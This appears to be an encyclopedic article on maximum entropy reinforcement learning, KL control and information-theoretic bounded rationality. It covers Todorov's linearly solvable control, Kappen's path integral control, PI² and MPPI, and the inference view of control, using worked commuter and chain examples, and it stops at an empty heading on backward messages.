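# Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, KL control and information-theoretic bounded rationality

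## The shared formula and the six readings of it

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, KL control and information-theoretic bounded rationality are related theories of how an agent should choose. In all three, the agent maximizes reward minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from a reference behaviour. The best policy is usually random, and it differs from the reference behaviour by giving more probability to options that earn more reward. Control engineers, machine-learning researchers and theorists of bounded rationality all use this result but disagree about what the penalty is for.

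### States, actions and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another. At each step the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, points out that ignoring the past loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state to include the whole history. In practice designers avoid this because long histories are unwieldy.

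A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning methods look for such a policy, typically when the agent does not know in advance how the world works and has to learn by acting. Control theorists study the same loop, but they call the agent a controller and the world a plant, and they use costs instead of rewards. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (Garrabé and Russo, 2022) treats both fields as a single problem of choosing a probability function over actions.

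The penalty can make a stochastic policy better than any deterministic one. In the ordinary problem, which has no penalty, expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so the agent can always do as well by putting all its probability on one best action.

### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

A commuter with three routes to work will serve as the example throughout. Left to habit, she takes the main road on 90 mornings in 100, a back street on 9 and an unpaved track on 1. The back street is one minute faster than the main road, and the track is three minutes faster. Her reference distribution is Q = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and her rewards, in minutes saved, are U = (0, 1, 3).

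The entropy of a distribution P measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and log n when n options are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares two distributions:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P assigns positive probability to something that has zero probability under Q. It is also asymmetric, because it averages over P. Dropping a rare habit produces a much smaller divergence than adopting it exclusively. If the commuter resolved never to use the track and kept her other habits in proportion, the divergence from Q would be 0.01 nats. If she resolved to use only the track, it would be log 100, or 4.6 nats.

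The penalized objective puts the two ingredients together. The agent chooses P to maximize

E[U] − λ KL(P||Q),

where the expectation is under P. The number λ is the temperature, a name borrowed from statistical physics: it is the amount of reward the agent gives up per nat of divergence. In the example its unit is minutes per nat. Notation varies a good deal between papers. *GIFT* (2026), on the training of language models, has λ in the same place as here, while Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use the inverse, so that a high value means a sharper choice.

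### The best policy and its value

The solution takes a few lines. Let Z be the sum over x of Q(x) exp(U(x)/λ), and define a distribution G by

G(x) = Q(x) exp(U(x)/λ) / Z.

Taking logarithms, log G(x) = log Q(x) + U(x)/λ − log Z. Subtract this from log P(x), average under P, multiply by λ and rearrange:

E[U] − λ KL(P||Q) = λ log Z − λ KL(P||G).

The left side is the objective. On the right, λ log Z does not depend on P, and the last term lowers the total unless P equals G, when it is zero. So G is the unique best policy, and λ log Z is the highest value the objective can reach. Dymetman (2026) argues this way in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and stresses that the proof requires only that KL divergence is never negative. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows the more common route of setting a derivative to zero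 under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. This gives the same G, but the identity also shows that any other policy P falls short of the optimum by exactly λ KL(P||G).

G is the Gibbs policy, also called the Boltzmann or softmax policy. The quantity λ log Z is the soft value, or free energy. Ortega and colleagues call it the certainty-equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent values as much as facing the decision.

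The table gives the numbers for the commuter.

| Case | Main road | Back street | Track | Mean reward | KL from reference | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | – |
| Habit as reference, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Habit as reference, λ = 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2.92 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Uniform reference, λ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 2.65 | 0.57 | 2.07 |

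At λ = 1 the commuter leans towards the faster routes but mostly keeps to the main road. Always taking the track would gain her 3 minutes but incur a penalty of 4.6, which is worse than ignoring the rewards. At λ = 1/3 the penalty is only 1.5, and she almost always takes the track. By habit she is 90 times as likely to take the main road as the track, and the reward multiplies the track's odds by exp(3/λ), so the track becomes the more likely choice once λ falls below about 0.67.

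The last row keeps the temperature at 1 and the rewards the same, but replaces habit with a uniform reference over the three routes. The track's share rises from 15% to 84%. We can therefore predict very little about an agent's behavior from its temperature without knowing the reference.

The policy approaches Q as λ grows without limit, and the soft value falls to the average reward under Q, here 0.12. As λ shrinks to zero, the soft value rises to the highest available reward and the policy concentrates on the best action. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability in proportion to Q. Ortega and colleagues give this limit as uniform over the best actions, which is right only where Q gives those actions equal probability. An action with zero probability under Q stays at zero whatever its reward.

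### Entropy as a special case, and the scale of rewards

If the reference is uniform over n actions, then log Q(x) is −log n everywhere, and the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P||uniform) = log n − H(P).

Penalizing divergence from the uniform distribution is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, up to the constant λ log n. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning maximizes reward plus λ times entropy, and both Dymetman and Murphy derive this objective as KL control with a uniform reference.

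For a single decision, the constant does not affect which policy is best. Over many steps, this holds only if every path has the same number of steps and the same number of actions at each step. Otherwise, the two objectives can favor different policies. An entropy bonus gives the agent up to λ log n for every extra step, which is 1.1 units of reward with three actions and λ = 1. The agent therefore has a reason to prolong the episode or seek out states with many actions. A penalty for divergence from uniform creates no such incentive.

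Any reference can also be treated as uniform by changing the reward. Levine (2018), in the widely used tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that assuming a uniform prior over actions therefore loses no generality. The change follows from the fact that Q(x) exp(U(x)/λ) equals exp([U(x) + λ log Q(x)]/λ). For the commuter at λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are −0.11, −1.41 and −1.61, so the track ranks last even though it saves the most time. At λ = 1/3 they are −0.04, 0.20 and 1.46, and the track ranks first. The translation is exact, but one has to redo it whenever the temperature changes, and the adjusted reward no longer represents what anyone wants.

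Reward and temperature enter the Gibbs policy only through the ratio U/λ, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on behaviour as dividing λ by ten. This matters in practice because the units of a reward are often arbitrary. If the commuter recorded seconds instead of minutes and left λ at 1, she would take the track practically every day. Levine drops the temperature from his equations and scales the reward instead, with ordinary reinforcement learning as the limit of infinitely large rewards. Adding a constant to every reward in a state doesn't change the choice there, because the constant cancels against Z, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows state by state.

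An observer who knows Q and watches the choices therefore cannot recover the temperature, and so cannot tell whether an agent cares little about the rewards or finds it hard to depart from habit. Ortega and colleagues give a formula for pairs of problems that have different temperatures and rewards but the same policy and soft value. By that formula, a commuter with λ = 1/3 and rewards of 0.20, 0.53 and 1.20 behaves just like the one with λ = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

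### Many steps

A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions. Its probability is a product: the probability of the first state, then at each step the policy's probability for the action and the world's probability for the next state. Take two agents in the same world, one with policy P and one with the reference policy Q, and divide the probabilities that they give to the same trajectory. The first state and all the world's own probabilities cancel, and only the ratios of action probabilities remain. Take the logarithm and average over what the first agent does, and the result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

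KL over trajectories = the expected sum, over steps, of KL(P(·|s)||Q(·|s)).

Some papers, including *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021), apply the penalty to whole trajectories, and others apply it to each step. If the agent cannot change the environment's probabilities, the chain rule makes the trajectory penalty equal to the sum of the per-step penalties. For five mornings of commuting at λ = 1, the total penalty is 5 × 0.33, or about 1.7 nats.

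That sum runs over the states the agent itself visits, and a step adds nothing to it when the agent acts as the reference would. If the agent departs from the reference once, at a fork, and afterwards behaves exactly as the reference would in whatever situation follows, only the fork adds to the sum, however different the rest of the path turns out to be. A small divergence can therefore have large consequences.

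Solving the many-step problem means working backwards from the end, as in ordinary dynamic programming. Let W(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s plus the expected soft value of the state that follows. Then

V(s) = λ log Σ Q(a|s) exp(W(s,a)/λ),

and the best policy in s is the Gibbs policy with W in place of U. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes explicit that future divergence costs sit inside the value of continuing: a state from which every good option is a costly departure is already worth less when the agent decides whether to go there. As λ goes to zero, these values converge to the ordinary optimal ones.

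In a deterministic environment, the soft values of successive states cancel along the path, so each trajectory has probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(total reward/λ). *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) gives the derivation. This formula fails in a stochastic environment because the agent can reweight its own actions but not the environment's random transitions.

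### What the penalty might be for

Dymetman traces the exponential form through control theory in 2005 and 2007, maximum entropy reinforcement learning in 2010 and the fine-tuning of language models in the 2020s, and judges that the language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently. Each community had its own reason for wanting the penalty. This has led to six readings of the penalty, which differ over what Q and λ stand for.

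1. For Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen the penalty is a price of control: Q is what a system would do if nobody steered it, and divergence measures the effort of steering.
2. Levine, with Marc Toussaint and others before him, treats it as a by-product of inference, a term that appears by itself once one asks which actions are probable given that the agent acts well.
3. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, building on Brian Ziebart's maximum entropy framework, made it an aid to learning, because an agent that keeps its choices varied goes on exploring.
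4. Ortega, Braun and colleagues take it as a cost of deliberation, where Q is how the agent would choose without thinking and the divergence is the amount of thinking needed to choose otherwise.
5. On a fifth reading, whose best-known advocates are Benjamin Eysenbach and Levine, it is a hedge against error, since a policy that spreads its bets loses less when the rewards or the dynamics turn out to differ from what the agent assumed.
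6. Those who train language models on human feedback, among them Long Ouyang and colleagues, use it as a tie to trusted behaviour: Q is a model whose conduct people already find acceptable, and the penalty keeps the trained model near it.

The six readings overlap. Levine's work falls under two of them, and Ortega and colleagues also use their free energy to represent distrust of a model, which is close to the fifth reading. But the readings lead to different advice, and they differ on three questions.

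One question is whether the penalty limits the damage from a flawed objective. The reward an agent optimizes is often only a proxy for what its designers want. Suppose the three minutes the commuter expects to save by taking the track are a mistake, and it really loses her ten. With habit as reference and λ = 1, she still takes it on 15 mornings in 100 and loses 1.3 minutes a day on average. She would have lost almost nothing by following habit and ten minutes a day by plain maximization. But if the mistaken entry had been 10 instead of 3, she would have taken the track more than 99 times in 100 at the same temperature. How much the penalty protects against such errors matters for mild optimization, which relies on deliberately optimizing less than fully so that errors in the proxy do less damage.

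Whether the reference can be uniform also depends on what the penalty is for. A uniform reference works if the penalty is meant to keep an agent exploring, but not if it is meant to keep the agent near behaviour that people trust, since few people would trust an agent that acts at random. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the best policy for a language model under an entropy bonus alone, and the original model does not appear in the result.

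The readings also differ on whether the softness should last. If it is an aid to learning, it should be removed when learning is done. If it reflects the effort of deliberation, it should shrink as thinking becomes easier. If it reflects the effort of control, it should last as long as steering takes effort. If the penalty guards against a wrong proxy, there is reason to keep it until the proxy improves, however capable the agent has become. For the commuter, lowering λ from 1 to 1/3 raises the track's share from 15% to 97%, which is an excellent result if the track really saves three minutes.

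## The penalty as the price of steering a system: linearly solvable and path integral control

Todorov and Kappen began with systems that move without being controlled. A boat with its engine off drifts with the current, and the skipper burns fuel only to change its course. In their interpretation, the reference distribution corresponds to the drift and the KL divergence to the fuel. This penalty also simplifies computation, because it makes the nonlinear Bellman equation of dynamic programming linear.

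### Passive dynamics and the cost of changing them

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), describes a system by its passive dynamics: the probabilities p(x'|x) of moving from state x to each next state x' when nobody controls it. The agent has no list of actions. In each state it picks a new distribution u(x'|x) over next states, and the step costs it

q(x) + KL(u(·|x)||p(·|x)).

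The designer can freely set q(x), the cost of being in state x. This q is unrelated to the reference Q, which is written as p here. The agent minimizes its expected total cost until it reaches a goal state, where the costs stop. The temperature is 1, so all costs are in nats. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* includes a temperature λ in the same derivation, which is equivalent to dividing q by λ.

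Todorov interprets the divergence literally as a price. Before each transition, the controller promises a payment of log[u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] for every possible next state x', and afterwards it pays the amount promised for the state that occurs. The payment is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely, so the controller receives money when one of the less likely states occurs. The average payment equals the KL divergence.

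*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the simplest example. An agent can bias a fair coin, and heads costs 1 while tails costs nothing. Its best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38, including the penalty. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5, and ruling out heads altogether costs log 2, or 0.69.

Transitions with zero passive probability stay at zero, which Todorov considers an advantage because it stops the agent from jumping straight to the goal or making other physically impossible moves.

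### The linear Bellman equation

Let v(x), the cost-to-go, be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. It is the soft value with its sign reversed. Like any optimal value it satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the cost-to-go of a state to that of the states that can follow it:

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { KL(u(·|x)||p(·|x)) + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') }.

The minimization is the penalized problem of the previous section, with p as the reference and −v(x') as the reward. Its solution is therefore already known:

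v(x) = q(x) − log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')).

Now define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is high where the cost-to-go is low. Reversing the signs and exponentiating both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

This is the linear Bellman equation. The minimization has disappeared, and the unknown z appears only in a weighted sum. At a goal state that costs nothing, z is 1. The best transition rule is the Gibbs policy for this problem:

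u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / Σ p(y|x) z(y),

where the sum runs over all possible next states y.

The general soft problem does not simplify in this way. There the agent chooses an action and the next state is then drawn from the environment's dynamics, so the expected soft value of the next state appears inside an exponential, and this is not equal to the average of the exponentials. The linearity depends entirely on the assumption that the agent chooses the distribution of the next state directly, which removes the inner average.

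With n non-goal states, the agent solves a system of n linear equations once. Policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary problems, alternates between solving a linear system of that size to evaluate a policy and improving the policy. According to Todorov, the new method takes as much computation as half a step of policy iteration.

### A worked chain

Take a system with two states and an exit. From state 1 it either stays put or moves to state 2. From state 2 it either returns to 1 or exits. Each of these has passive probability 0.5, and each step costs 1. Since exp(−1)/2 is about 0.184, the equations are

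z1 = 0.184 (z1 + z2) and z2 = 0.184 (z1 + 1),

so that z1 ≈ 0.043 and z2 ≈ 0.192. The costs-to-go are 3.14 and 1.65. The transition rule raises the probability of moving from 1 to 2 to 0.192/(0.043 + 0.192), or 0.82, and the probability of exiting from 2 to 1/(1 + 0.043), or 0.96.

| Behaviour, starting in state 1 | Move 1→2 | Exit from 2 | Mean steps | Control cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
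| No control | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Best control | 0.82 | 0.96 | 2.32 | 0.82 | 3.14 |
| Certain exit in two steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 3.39 |

The agent steers more strongly in state 2, where a wrong turn sends it back to the start and adds 3.14 to its total cost. Staying in state 1 instead of moving on adds only 1.49. In neither state does the agent make the better move certain, because raising its probability further would add more to the penalty than it would save in steps.

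By the same arithmetic, states with several good continuations have a lower cost, even when the shortest path from them is no shorter. In a shortest-path example, Todorov compares a state from which every route is equally good with one from which only some routes are. The agent can follow the passive dynamics from the first state at no control cost, but has to steer from the second, at a cost of 0.6.

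### Endless tasks and combined tasks

Some tasks have no exit, such as keeping a machine running. The agent then minimizes its average cost per step, c, and the equation becomes

exp(−c) z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

In matrix form this is an eigenvector problem, because multiplying z by the matrix on the right scales it by exp(−c) without changing its direction. The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the average cost is minus the logarithm of that eigenvalue. If the agent keeps tossing its coin forever, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + exp(−1))/2, or 0.684, which gives the same 0.38 per toss as before. A computer can find the eigenvector by power iteration, which means repeatedly multiplying a starting guess by the matrix. Discounting puts an exponent on z, so the equation is no longer linear, although Todorov reports that the corresponding iteration still converges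 quickly.

Linearity also allows solved tasks to be combined by adding their desirabilities. Suppose the chain now has a left exit from state 1, replacing the option of staying there, and keeps the right exit from state 2. The agent has already solved the task of leaving only by the right exit and the task of leaving only by the left. In state 1 the desirabilities are 0.035 for the first task and 0.190 for the second. If either exit will do, the desirability is their sum, 0.225. The best policy for the new task is a mixture of the two old ones, weighted by their shares of that sum, which in state 1 are 84% for the left-exit policy and 16% for the right-exit policy.

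Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) state the general theorem in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. The tasks must share their passive dynamics and running costs, and may differ only in their terminal costs. The weights depend on the state, so the mixture changes as the system moves. The combination amounts to a soft "or", so adding desirabilities will not solve a task that requires the agent to visit both exits.

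### How much computation linearity saves

Todorov's largest test was a shortest-path problem on a 2003 map of the internet, with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. He used a random walk on the network as the passive dynamics and assigned a fixed cost ρ to every step before the destination. The control costs are bounded, so for large ρ the cost of the steps dominates and v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. In the chain above, setting ρ = 40 gives v/ρ = 2.03 for state 1 and 1.02 for state 2, which round down to the exact lengths.

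On the router map, rounding down at ρ = 40 gave every length correctly, and the program ran about five times as fast as dynamic programming adapted to the same problem. ρ can't be increased indefinitely, because exp(−ρ) eventually becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Todorov had not thoroughly compared the method with dedicated shortest-path algorithms, so the result shows only that it is faster than one reasonable alternative.

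The equation also gives a learning rule for an agent that does not know p or q. After each observed transition from x to x', the agent moves its estimate of z(x) a little towards exp(−q(x)) z(x'). Todorov calls this Z-learning and compares it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a value for every action in every state. He built pairs of grid worlds with identical optimal values, one suited to each method, and ran both methods under the same random policy. They converged equally fast on a small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one because it needs no estimates for separate actions and no maximization. The random policy probably exaggerates this advantage somewhat, since Q-learning does better when it explores less randomly, though Todorov notes that Z-learning can be improved in a similar way.

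### Noise and effort in continuous time

Robots and vehicles move continuously, and in continuous time the price reading has its best support. Consider a position x that drifts at rate a(x), receives a push u from the controller and jitters at random with variance σ² per unit of time. Over a short interval h, the passive dynamics give a Gaussian distribution with mean x + ha(x) and variance hσ². The push shifts the mean by hu and leaves the variance alone. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which here is

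h u²/(2σ²).

This is a quadratic penalty on control effort, which control engineers routinely use to limit energy use or encourage smoothness. Anyone who uses it on a system of this kind is already doing KL control, whether or not they believe that control effort is inherently measured in nats.

If the effort penalty is (R/2)u², where R is the weight on effort, then setting it equal to λ times the divergence gives λ = Rσ². The designer therefore can't choose the temperature λ freely once the noise and R are known. The temperature is higher when the system is noisier or effort is penalized more heavily.

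With several directions of movement, this identity becomes a restriction. The same temperature applies to every direction, so the control cost in each direction must be inversely proportional to the noise there, and noise and control must act through the same channels. If gusts pushed a drone sideways but never vertically, for example, the theory would require an infinite control cost for vertical thrust. The designer can still choose the state cost freely, but cannot choose the control cost separately from the noise.

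The linear equation survives the change to continuous time. In one dimension the best push is u = −σ²v'(x), downhill on the cost-to-go, and substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

0 = q + a v' + (σ²/2) v'' − (σ²/2)(v')².

The squared slope makes this nonlinear. Putting v = −log z cancels it and leaves

q z = a z' + (σ²/2) z''.

In discrete problems the agent can change the distribution of the next state in any way, while in the continuous problem it can only shift the mean. The results still agree because, over a vanishingly short interval, the optimal policy only needs to shift the mean. Todorov shows that the continuous problem is a limiting case of the discrete one.

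### Averages over uncontrolled paths

The Feynman–Kac formula, a result from probability theory, expresses the solution of such an equation as an average over random paths:

z(x) = E[exp(−total state cost along the path)],

where the paths start at x and follow the passive dynamics. The discrete version comes from substituting the linear Bellman equation into itself until every path has reached a goal. In the first chain, the direct path from state 1 to the exit has passive probability 0.25 and costs 2, so it contributes 0.25 × exp(−2), or 0.034, to a total of 0.043. That is 78% of the total, and under the best control the agent takes the direct path 78% of the time. Each path's controlled probability is its passive probability times exp(−cost), divided by z. A quarter of the uncontrolled runs, properly weighted, account for more than three quarters of the controlled ones.

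Control based on averages of this kind is called path integral control, after the sums over paths in physics. Kappen developed it in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), and one of his examples shows that noise can change what an agent should do, and not merely how precisely it does it. A particle has to arrive at one of two targets in a time T from now, and random jitter moves it with variance ν per unit of time. Put the targets at +1 and −1 and let there be no other state cost. By the Feynman–Kac formula, z(x) is proportional to the chance that an uncontrolled particle ends at one target or the other, a sum of two Gaussian curves. The best push is ν z'/z, which works out as

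u = [tanh(x/(νT)) − x]/T.

Because tanh(y) is close to y for small y, the push near the middle is about x(1/(νT) − 1)/T. The controller therefore steers the particle back towards the middle while νT is greater than 1, and towards the nearer target once νT falls below 1.

With ν = 1, a particle at 0.2 and two units of time left, the best push is −0.05, slightly away from the nearer target. With half a unit left, it is +0.36. A controller that ignored the noise would head for +1 from the start, with a push of 0.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Kappen ran both controllers with the same random jitter. The one that allowed for noise kept the particle near the middle with small corrections until about one unit of time remained, then steered it to a target. Early on, the jitter is likely to carry the particle towards one target or the other anyway, so effort spent choosing between them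 would probably be wasted. Kappen calls the moment of commitment symmetry breaking, by analogy with physical systems that settle into one of two equivalent states.

The randomness here comes from the system, and the control input has a definite value at every moment. The softness should therefore remain as long as the system is noisy, however well the agent plans.

### Sampling in practice: PI² and MPPI

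The path formula suggests a way to control a system without solving any equation. The controller simulates many uncontrolled runs from the present state, weights each by exp(−cost/λ), and averages the random pushes with which the runs began. This weighted average estimates the best push. For example, if three runs began with pushes of −1, 0.5 and 2 and had costs of 2, 3 and 5, their normalized weights at λ = 1 are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the estimated push is −0.5. At λ = 1/4, the first run gets 98% of the weight and the estimate is −0.97.

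The runs are independent, so a computer can simulate them in parallel. The costs also need not be smooth. But good runs may be rare. If uncontrolled motion gets a robot through a doorway once in a million attempts, a thousand simulations will almost certainly include no successes, and the average will be useless. Low temperatures make this worse because a few low-cost runs then get nearly all the weight in the average.

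Practical algorithms therefore search near the best plan so far. One example is PI² (policy improvement with path integrals), which Evangelos Theodorou and colleagues introduced in 2010. It improves a movement described by a modest number of parameters. The robot performs the movement several times with random changes to the parameters. The algorithm averages the changes, giving the most weight to those from the best attempts, adds the average to the parameters and repeats. Roboticists have used PI² to plan movements and adjust how stiffly a robot holds its joints.

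Grady Williams and colleagues developed model predictive path integral control (MPPI) for autonomous driving. It runs while the vehicle is moving. At each control step, the computer randomly perturbs the current sequence of planned commands many times, simulates the outcomes and computes the weighted average. The vehicle carries out the first command, and the rest of the sequence becomes the starting point for the next step.

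The penalty is harder to interpret as the price of steering in these algorithms. If the designer samples around the current plan and corrects the weights for that change, the average still estimates the solution of the original problem. Without the correction, the current plan becomes the reference, and the penalty limits how far one update can move the plan. λ is then a setting that the designer tunes rather than the product of an energy price and a measured noise level.

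### When the agent cannot choose transitions directly

The main objection to the discrete theory is that few agents can set the probability of each next state at will. A driver, for example, can only steer, accelerate and brake. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* points out that when ordinary control inputs must produce the transitions, the problem does not in general have an exact solution for the policy.

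Todorov responds by embedding ordinary problems in the linear class. An ordinary problem might have a few named actions, each with its own cost and distribution over next states. Todorov looks for passive dynamics p and a state cost q such that, for every action, q plus the divergence of that action's distribution from p equals the action's cost. He then solves the linear problem and replaces each best transition distribution with the available action whose distribution is nearest to it.

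Consider a state with two successors, A and B. The first action leads to A with probability 0.8 and has cost 1. The second leads to B with probability 0.8 and has cost 2. The embedding then requires passive probabilities of 0.84 for A and 0.16 for B, with q ≈ 0.99. Under these passive dynamics, the first action needs almost no control and the second needs about one nat.

The approximation worked well in Todorov's two tests. On a grid world with obstacles and random costs, the values in one problem accounted for 98.6% of the variance in the values in the other (R² = 0.986). In a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear and 50 time steps, R² was 0.993. The resulting policy had a cost 0.9% above the true optimum, compared with 64% above for a random policy. Todorov had no theoretical bounds on the error, so the evidence was limited to these two well-behaved problems.

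The embedding makes the computation possible, but the penalty is then a price of control only in a figurative sense. The 0.84 in the example is chosen to make the KL divergence reproduce a cost that someone had already specified in another way. It does not describe what the system does when left alone.

*Jump Operator Planning* (2020), by Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, reintroduces ordinary actions. The agent controls only the distribution of its next action, and the environment's dynamics stay fixed. The equation remains linear if each action has a deterministic outcome. If outcomes are random, the equation is nonlinear, but an iterative method can still solve it.

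*Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (Ito and Kashima, 2022) identifies a sharper difficulty in continuous spaces. When a system moves in discrete steps and receives Gaussian noise, the controller can shift the mean of the next state but not its variance, so it generally cannot produce the theory's optimal distribution. Ito and Kashima show that to do so, the input would have to depend on the value of the noise at that same step, before the noise has acted.

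They therefore treated the system itself as deterministic and redefined the reference as its behavior when random noise replaces the control input. The best policy reweights that noise distribution by the desirability of the state to which each input leads. The linear equation and the sampling formula still hold, and the controller no longer needs foreknowledge. It must randomize, however, because a deterministic input would have infinite divergence from the reference. Since all the randomness now comes from the controller, the model cannot represent wind or any other disturbance that the controller does not generate.

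Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, took a different approach to continuous states. They drove simulated robots with random inputs, fitted a model with a small number of hidden discrete states to the recorded motion, and solved the eigenvector problem for the hidden states. The controller then applied an input proportional to the difference between the robot's predicted motion with and without control. An exact version handled small problems such as swinging up a pendulum, and an approximate one scaled to a problem with 25 dimensions. But the passive dynamics depended on the strength of the random inputs. If they were too weak, the robot visited only a small part of its range, and if they were too strong, the fitted model contained transitions that the robot could not make.

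Even where the assumptions hold, the desirability function z can be hard to represent. In *Nonparametric Infinite Horizon Kullback-Leibler Stochastic Control*, Pan and Theodorou (2014) warn that methods that build z from a fixed set of simple functions may converge to a wrong answer. They propose fitting z directly to sampled states.

### Attitudes to risk

KL control as Todorov defined it is risk-neutral, meaning that the agent minimizes expected cost and ignores its spread. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, showed that it belongs to a family of linearly solvable problems. They replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergences, which are indexed by a number α, and changed the objective to match. The problem is ordinary KL control at α = 0, and the agent is risk-averse when α is positive and risk-seeking when it is negative. The transition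 rule has the same form for every α, but the cost-to-go differs.

In the chain from state 1 to the exit, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases the probability of moving from 1 to 2 from 0.82 to 0.84, and the probability of exiting from 2 from 0.96 to 0.98. At α = −1 these probabilities fall to 0.79 and 0.93. A cautious agent uses more control to avoid a long delay.

Dvijotham and Todorov also describe the cautious case as a game. The controller proposes a distribution over next states, and an adversary substitutes a worse one, subject to a KL penalty for the difference. The adversary grows stronger as α rises. At α = 1 their effects cancel, and the system follows its passive dynamics. Their *Linearly Solvable Markov Games* extends the linear theory to two-player games and claims that, with the second player added, the theory can apply to any noisy dynamical system, which would remove much of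 the restriction on the noise.

Bhole and colleagues unify these approaches by separately penalizing two changes that Todorov's divergence combines. One penalty, with temperature λ_P, applies to moving the agent's policy away from a reference policy. The other, with temperature λ_S, applies to moving the transition probabilities away from the true ones. This second change is imaginary and used only for planning. If its penalty is infinite, the agent plans with the true dynamics and the problem is the general soft problem of the previous section. If λ_S is positive and finite, the agent plans as though it could shift the transitions in its favor, subject to the penalty. If λ_S is negative, it plans as though an opponent were shifting them against it, also subject to a penalty.

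Suppose an action leads to a future cost of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its expected cost under the true dynamics is 2. With λ_S = 1, the cost assigned to the action is −log[(1 + exp(−4))/2], or about 0.68, and with λ_S = −1 it is about 3.32.

Bhole and colleagues show that the linear equation, the path formula and the composition of solved tasks all hold when λ_P and λ_S are equal and positive. Setting them equal is harmless in the setting Todorov assumed, where the agent can alter the transitions and is penalized for doing so. If the agent cannot control the world's randomness, the same equation produces a plan that relies on luck, an optimism that also arises from exact probabilistic inference. In a deterministic world the difference disappears because no outcome depends on chance.

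Their framework also covers repeated planning, in which the designer solves the penalized problem, takes the solution as the new reference policy and solves again. No round increases the original, unpenalized cost, and the policies converge to the solution of the original problem. As they converge, each policy's divergence from the previous one falls to zero, and so does the control penalty.

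## The penalty as a by-product of inference: control as a probabilistic question

Todorov and Kappen included the KL penalty when they defined the control problem. Toussaint, Rawlik and Levine started without a penalty and described the agent and its world as a probability model. They assumed that the agent had acted well and used Bayes' rule to infer which actions it had probably taken. The penalty appears in the result. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) traces this approach to papers by Attias in 2003 and Toussaint in 2009. Rawlik and Toussaint applied it to random systems in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010), and Levine wrote the version that most researchers now cite. Ziebart arrived at the same equations while working on how to predict another person's behaviour.

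### Optimality as an observed event

The model has a state and an action at each step, and these two determine the probabilities of the next state. Levine adds a third variable, O, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if not. Its probability depends on the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a)/λ).

If exp(r/λ) is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so no reward r may be positive. The designer can ensure this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, which changes nothing if all trajectories have the same length. Alternatively, one can drop the restriction by treating exp(r/λ) as a weight, as Ziebart did.

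The agent computes the posterior distribution of its actions as if it had observed O = 1 at every step, although O is never observed. The reference distribution Q is the prior, which gives the probabilities of the actions before rewards are taken into account.

Subtracting 3 from the commuter's rewards for her three routes gives −3, −2 and 0. At λ = 1, the probabilities that each route is "optimal" are 0.05, 0.14 and 1. Multiplying these by her habitual probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rescaling gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15, the same Gibbs policy as before. The total before rescaling is 0.067, which is the prior probability that her choice is "optimal". Its logarithm is −2.70, and adding back the 3 gives her soft value of 0.30.

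### Backward messages and soft values

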